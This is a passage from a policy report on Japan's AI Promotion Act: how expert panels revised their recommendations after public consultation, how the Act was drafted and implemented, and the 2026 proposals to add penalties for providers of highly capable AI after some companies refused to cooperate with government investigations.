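The addition about the guideline helped rights holders most, because the draft had not specified what the guideline should contain. But the panels wrote only that it was important to consider such advice, and nobody gained a right to find out whether a developer had used their work. Amazon and BSA had asked the government not to duplicate the AI Guidelines for Business, and Google and JEITA had wanted it to avoid detail. The panels' short list of examples was a limited concession to rights holders that did not impose the detailed requirements these companies feared.

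The passage on labelling was even weaker. The recording industry, NAFCA and many individuals had asked for compulsory labels or watermarks, and the panels replied that other countries had some such requirements. When the government consulted on the guideline itself in December 2025, respondents again asked for compulsory labels and more openness about training data.

JEITA had suggested that any new legislation should concentrate on the two risks for which the panels' risk table listed no law: harmful relationships between people and AI, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence. An individual then proposed listing the suicide prevention act under the first, and the panels added it. This removed one of the two gaps from the table, though the law had not changed. The secretariat's list of edits described labour law as an addition, but the panels had already included employment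 law and had only switched to a broader term.

The wording on human rights had a clearer source. The AI Governance Association, an industry body, objected to the unfamiliar Japanese phrase for accountable administration and proposed "democracy and human rights", citing a 2024 G7 ministerial declaration. The panels kept the phrase and added fundamental rights and privacy after it, both in the passage on requests for cooperation and in the conclusion. The addition gave companies and individuals a stronger basis for objecting to an intrusive request, although the panels did not say who would judge whether officials had respected these principles.

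The same association persuaded the panels to correct an important phrase. The draft described their preferred kind of statute as one "without regulation", even though it would set out duties for companies. The final text called it a statute "without penalties", which is what the panels had meant.

An individual had suggested that Japan should aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI, instead of the easiest place to develop it. The panels kept the original goal and added "human-centred values" beside it. They also added a sentence that the government should be able to assess and respond to developments quickly. The secretariat left this sentence, the reference to human rights and the new closing words off its list of main changes, although each is more relevant to how the government should act than the update on an international AI partnership, which it did list.

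According to the minutes of the 4 February meeting, the secretariat told the panels that the edits did not alter the substance. One member agreed that the basic ideas had hardly changed but thought the text now took more concerns into account. The secretariat was right about the recommendations, because the panels added no penalty, disclosure duty or right to compensation, and gave no company an exemption it had asked for. But the edits did change what officials could cite when they wrote the guideline or asked a company for information. When Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for science and technology policy, described how the government had responded to the public, he mentioned a milder change, the new sentence on retraining and AI literacy.

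## How much of the report became law, and how has it worked since?

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, less than four months after the panels adopted their final text. The act gave a legal basis to most of what the panels had asked of the government. It also gave companies a duty to cooperate, but set no penalty for refusing, and some companies then refused. By late November 2026 the government was preparing an amendment with penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

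### The order for a bill

When the panels approved the draft on 26 December 2024, Matsuo asked the government to work on a bill quickly. Ishiba then told Kiuchi and other ministers to prepare one "along the lines of" the draft and bring it to the Diet early, according to the minutes. He announced a headquarters of all ministers, a guideline based on the Hiroshima AI Process, guidance on government purchases of AI, and investigations of malicious cases. The public consultation opened the next day. The Japan Times reported that the bill could reach the Diet in the 2025 ordinary session at the earliest.

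Cabinet Office officials were already drafting the bill. They explained it in papers for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the wording of government bills. The copies of these papers come from a lawyer's website, not an official one.

The first paper is dated December 2024 with no day, so officials may have written it before or after Ishiba's order. It already contained the headquarters, the basic plan, the guideline and the surveys, and it had no penalties. Officials wanted the cabinet to approve the bill in late February. They justified the headquarters partly by citing Ishiba's policy speech of 4 October 2024, in which he promised a stronger command function for AI. The recommendation to strengthen that function was therefore already government policy almost three months before the panels approved the draft.

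By 20 January 2025, three days before the consultation closed, officials and the Bureau were discussing individual words. The bill committed Japan to playing a leading role in international cooperation on AI. The Bureau pointed out that this also depended on other countries, and officials changed the text to say that Japan would strive for such a role. The Bureau also asked why businesses "must" cooperate with government measures. Officials answered that businesses expect to profit from a technology that can encourage crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, so they may bear some responsibility for helping the state ensure that it is used properly.

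The papers show that officials had chosen the kind of law before the public could comment on whether Japan needed a stricter one. The many individuals who asked for penalties were in effect asking the government to reverse a decision. The papers don't prove, though, that officials ignored the comments. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, 24 days after the panels adopted the final text, which left some time for changes. But the edits of 20 January all answered the Bureau's questions, and none made the bill stricter.

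### From recommendations to articles

The government promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025, and part of it took effect that day. The rest, including the provisions on the headquarters, took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act.

| Recommendation | AI Promotion Act | Change from the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Command function | Articles 19 to 28: a headquarters under the prime minister, which can ask ministries for cooperation | None of substance |
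| Basic plan | Article 18: the government's basic policy on AI and the measures it should take | None of substance |
| Government guideline | Article 13: the state prepares a guideline in line with international norms | No list of suggested contents |
| Cooperation by companies | Article 7: businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with national and local measures | No explicit mention of foreign companies |
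| Surveys and investigations | Article 16: the state gathers information, analyses cases and takes measures such as guidance and advice | Mentions harm that has occurred, not likely harm |
| Continued review | Supplementary Article 2: the government reviews the Act and acts if necessary | None of substance |
| Certification | No provision | Left to companies and certifiers |
| Government procurement | No rules on purchases | Left to separate guidance |
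| Labels on AI-generated content | No duty | Left to the guideline and to technology |

The drafters modelled the bill on a 2014 law that promotes health and medical research, and its headquarters on the one in a 2002 law on intellectual property. Laws of this type set out principles, plans and general responsibilities, and usually leave enforcement to other laws. So although a company that refuses to cooperate breaches Article 7, officials cannot fine it or order it to comply.

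Article 7 also promotes the use of AI. The December paper described businesses' responsibility only as using AI to work more efficiently and create new industries. The January paper added the duty to cooperate. This brought the bill closer to the interim report, in which the panels had recommended a legal basis for requesting information.

The wording of Article 16 became narrower. The December paper covered likely as well as actual harm, as the panels had recommended. Under the Act, the state analyses cases in which an improper purpose or method has infringed people's rights and interests, and then takes "guidance, advice, provision of information and other necessary measures". The article also covers general information-gathering, so officials can still ask about a danger that has not yet caused harm, but their position is weaker than the panels intended. Lawyers were still discussing the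 point in October 2026.

The Act does not cover certification or procurement. This follows the interim report, since the panels had never proposed a statute on either. In December 2024, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, promised guidance by the following spring on how the government buys and uses AI, and the Digital Agency issued it for generative AI in May 2025. The Act covers labels indirectly, because officials worded its definition of AI-related technology to include digital watermarks and "guardrails" that suppress improper output. The government can promote such tools under the Act, but no company has to use them.

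### The headquarters, the basic plan and the guideline

The people who wrote the interim report kept much of their influence under the Act. The headquarters' new expert panel first met on 19 September 2025, with Matsuo again as chair. According to the minutes, 13 of the 16 members present had belonged to the Study Group or the AI Strategic Council. The other three came from the AI companies Sakana AI and ABEJA and the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Kakinuma, the Study Group's only member from a consumer body, was not among those present.

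The government adopted the first basic plan in December 2025. According to the official outline, the plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, wording the panels settled on after the consultation. Officials divided the measures into four groups: faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in governance, and continuing change in society. Only the governance group deals mainly with risk.

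At the headquarters on 19 December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version of the plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets and reforms to rules, training and data policy. Five working groups met on these subjects in February and March, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026.

In June 2026 the government took comments on the new draft for less than a week, compared with four weeks for the interim report. The Japan Association of New Economy complained, though it acknowledged that the consultation was voluntary. The short period mattered because officials had added a significant promise to use Article 16 investigations more flexibly and to keep reviewing the Act itself as more capable AI made risks more complex and serious.

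The association, which had earlier opposed penalties, proposed reducing a company's legal liability for harm that occurred even though the company had followed guidelines. It argued that companies would otherwise have no incentive to comply. The panels had suggested incentives only for certified companies.

The headquarters also adopted the guideline under Article 13 in December 2025. The guideline is voluntary, as the panels had recommended, and its full name refers to ensuring the "appropriateness" of AI research, development and use, the term the panels had used. Rights holders had asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. In August 2026, a government panel instead approved draft transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles cover domestic and foreign companies but have no legal force. しんぶん赤旗, the Communist Party's newspaper, called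 the result toothless and said it neglected the protection of rights.

More than a year after it was set up, the central headquarters had not ended confusion over who was responsible for regulation. In October 2026, experts on a separate government council on AI and digital reform asked for a clearer command function for regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

### Companies that did not cooperate

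On 18 November 2026, a working group on AI legislation reported in an outline that officials had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to the same news site. The group did not identify the businesses or the investigations.

This is the most direct evidence on the panels' main assumption, that a legal duty would work without penalties. For at least some companies, it did not. But the evidence is thin, because the working group did not say how many requests or refusals there were, and it mentioned the refusals to argue for stronger powers. The evidence also doesn't show whether the companies were foreign, as the panels' critics would have predicted.

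Members of the working group were less negative at their first meeting, on 28 October. One said voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when they feared harm but none had occurred. A third pointed out that sector laws mostly regulate the use of AI, leaving the development and testing of models without rules. The remarks are from the anonymised minutes, which 日本時事新聞 summarised on 12 November.

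### The proposed penalties

The move towards penalties came from much the same group of people as the earlier decision to avoid them. George Shishido, the law professor who had given evidence to the Study Group, chairs the working group. Three of the other six members had belonged to the Study Group and one to the AI Strategic Council. Another is the chief executive of ABEJA, whose lawyer had also given evidence in 2024.

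The group moved fast:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October | First meeting, on the limits of the current Act |
| 11 November | Officials propose safety duties, reports, recommendations and orders; six companies give evidence |
| 18 November | Outline of the group's conclusions |
| 27 November | Outline of a draft bill |

Officials sorted AI by capability and type of risk. They saw a strong need for binding law only for highly capable AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that could behave unexpectedly and seriously disrupt society. They left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. The panels had proposed no specific measures against such attacks or against loss of control.

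Under the outline of 18 November, the scheme would work in four steps:

1. A provider of highly capable AI would have to take measures to keep it safe.
2. It would have to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
3. If its measures were inadequate, the government could recommend improvements and then order them.
4. A provider that broke its reporting duties or disobeyed an order would face a penalty.

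The group called these penalties "indirect" because poor safety measures would not themselves be an offence. It still thought it wrong to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both. The proposal would therefore add the penalty for refusing to cooperate that the panels had left out, but only for the most capable systems. A company providing ordinary software to screen job applicants could still refuse without penalty.

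The group wanted to cover foreign providers explicitly if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. Companies that only build another firm's AI into their products would probably have lighter duties, since the firm supplying the AI is better placed to make it safe. The group set no threshold for capability. One member argued that developers would need less and less computation for a given capability, so officials would also have to measure what models can do. The panels had raised the same doubt two years earlier, and the government still had no better measure ready.

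The companies disagreed, as they had in 2024. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted other countries to accept the same evaluations and reports. Google opposed duties that apply before a model's release, and wanted incident reports mainly for cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would carry the burden alone if the government could not enforce the rules abroad. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers that OpenAI and Sakana AI submitted.

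The group attributed the change partly to events since the Act, citing growing concern in 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and unexpected behaviour, and the duties that the EU and California now place on developers. The refusals under Article 16 were therefore one of several reasons, and Japan might have moved towards penalties even if every company had cooperated.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Faisal (2026), writing on a Pakistani technology site in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports proposed fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, and on-site inspections of companies whose safety measures are inadequate. Jiji's report does not include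 these figures. If they are right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million and far below the EU's €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A large foreign developer could easily afford it, so the threat of prison and the publicity might matter more.

The government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of 2026, according to a Kyodo report summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It still had to finalise the bill and submit it to the Diet.
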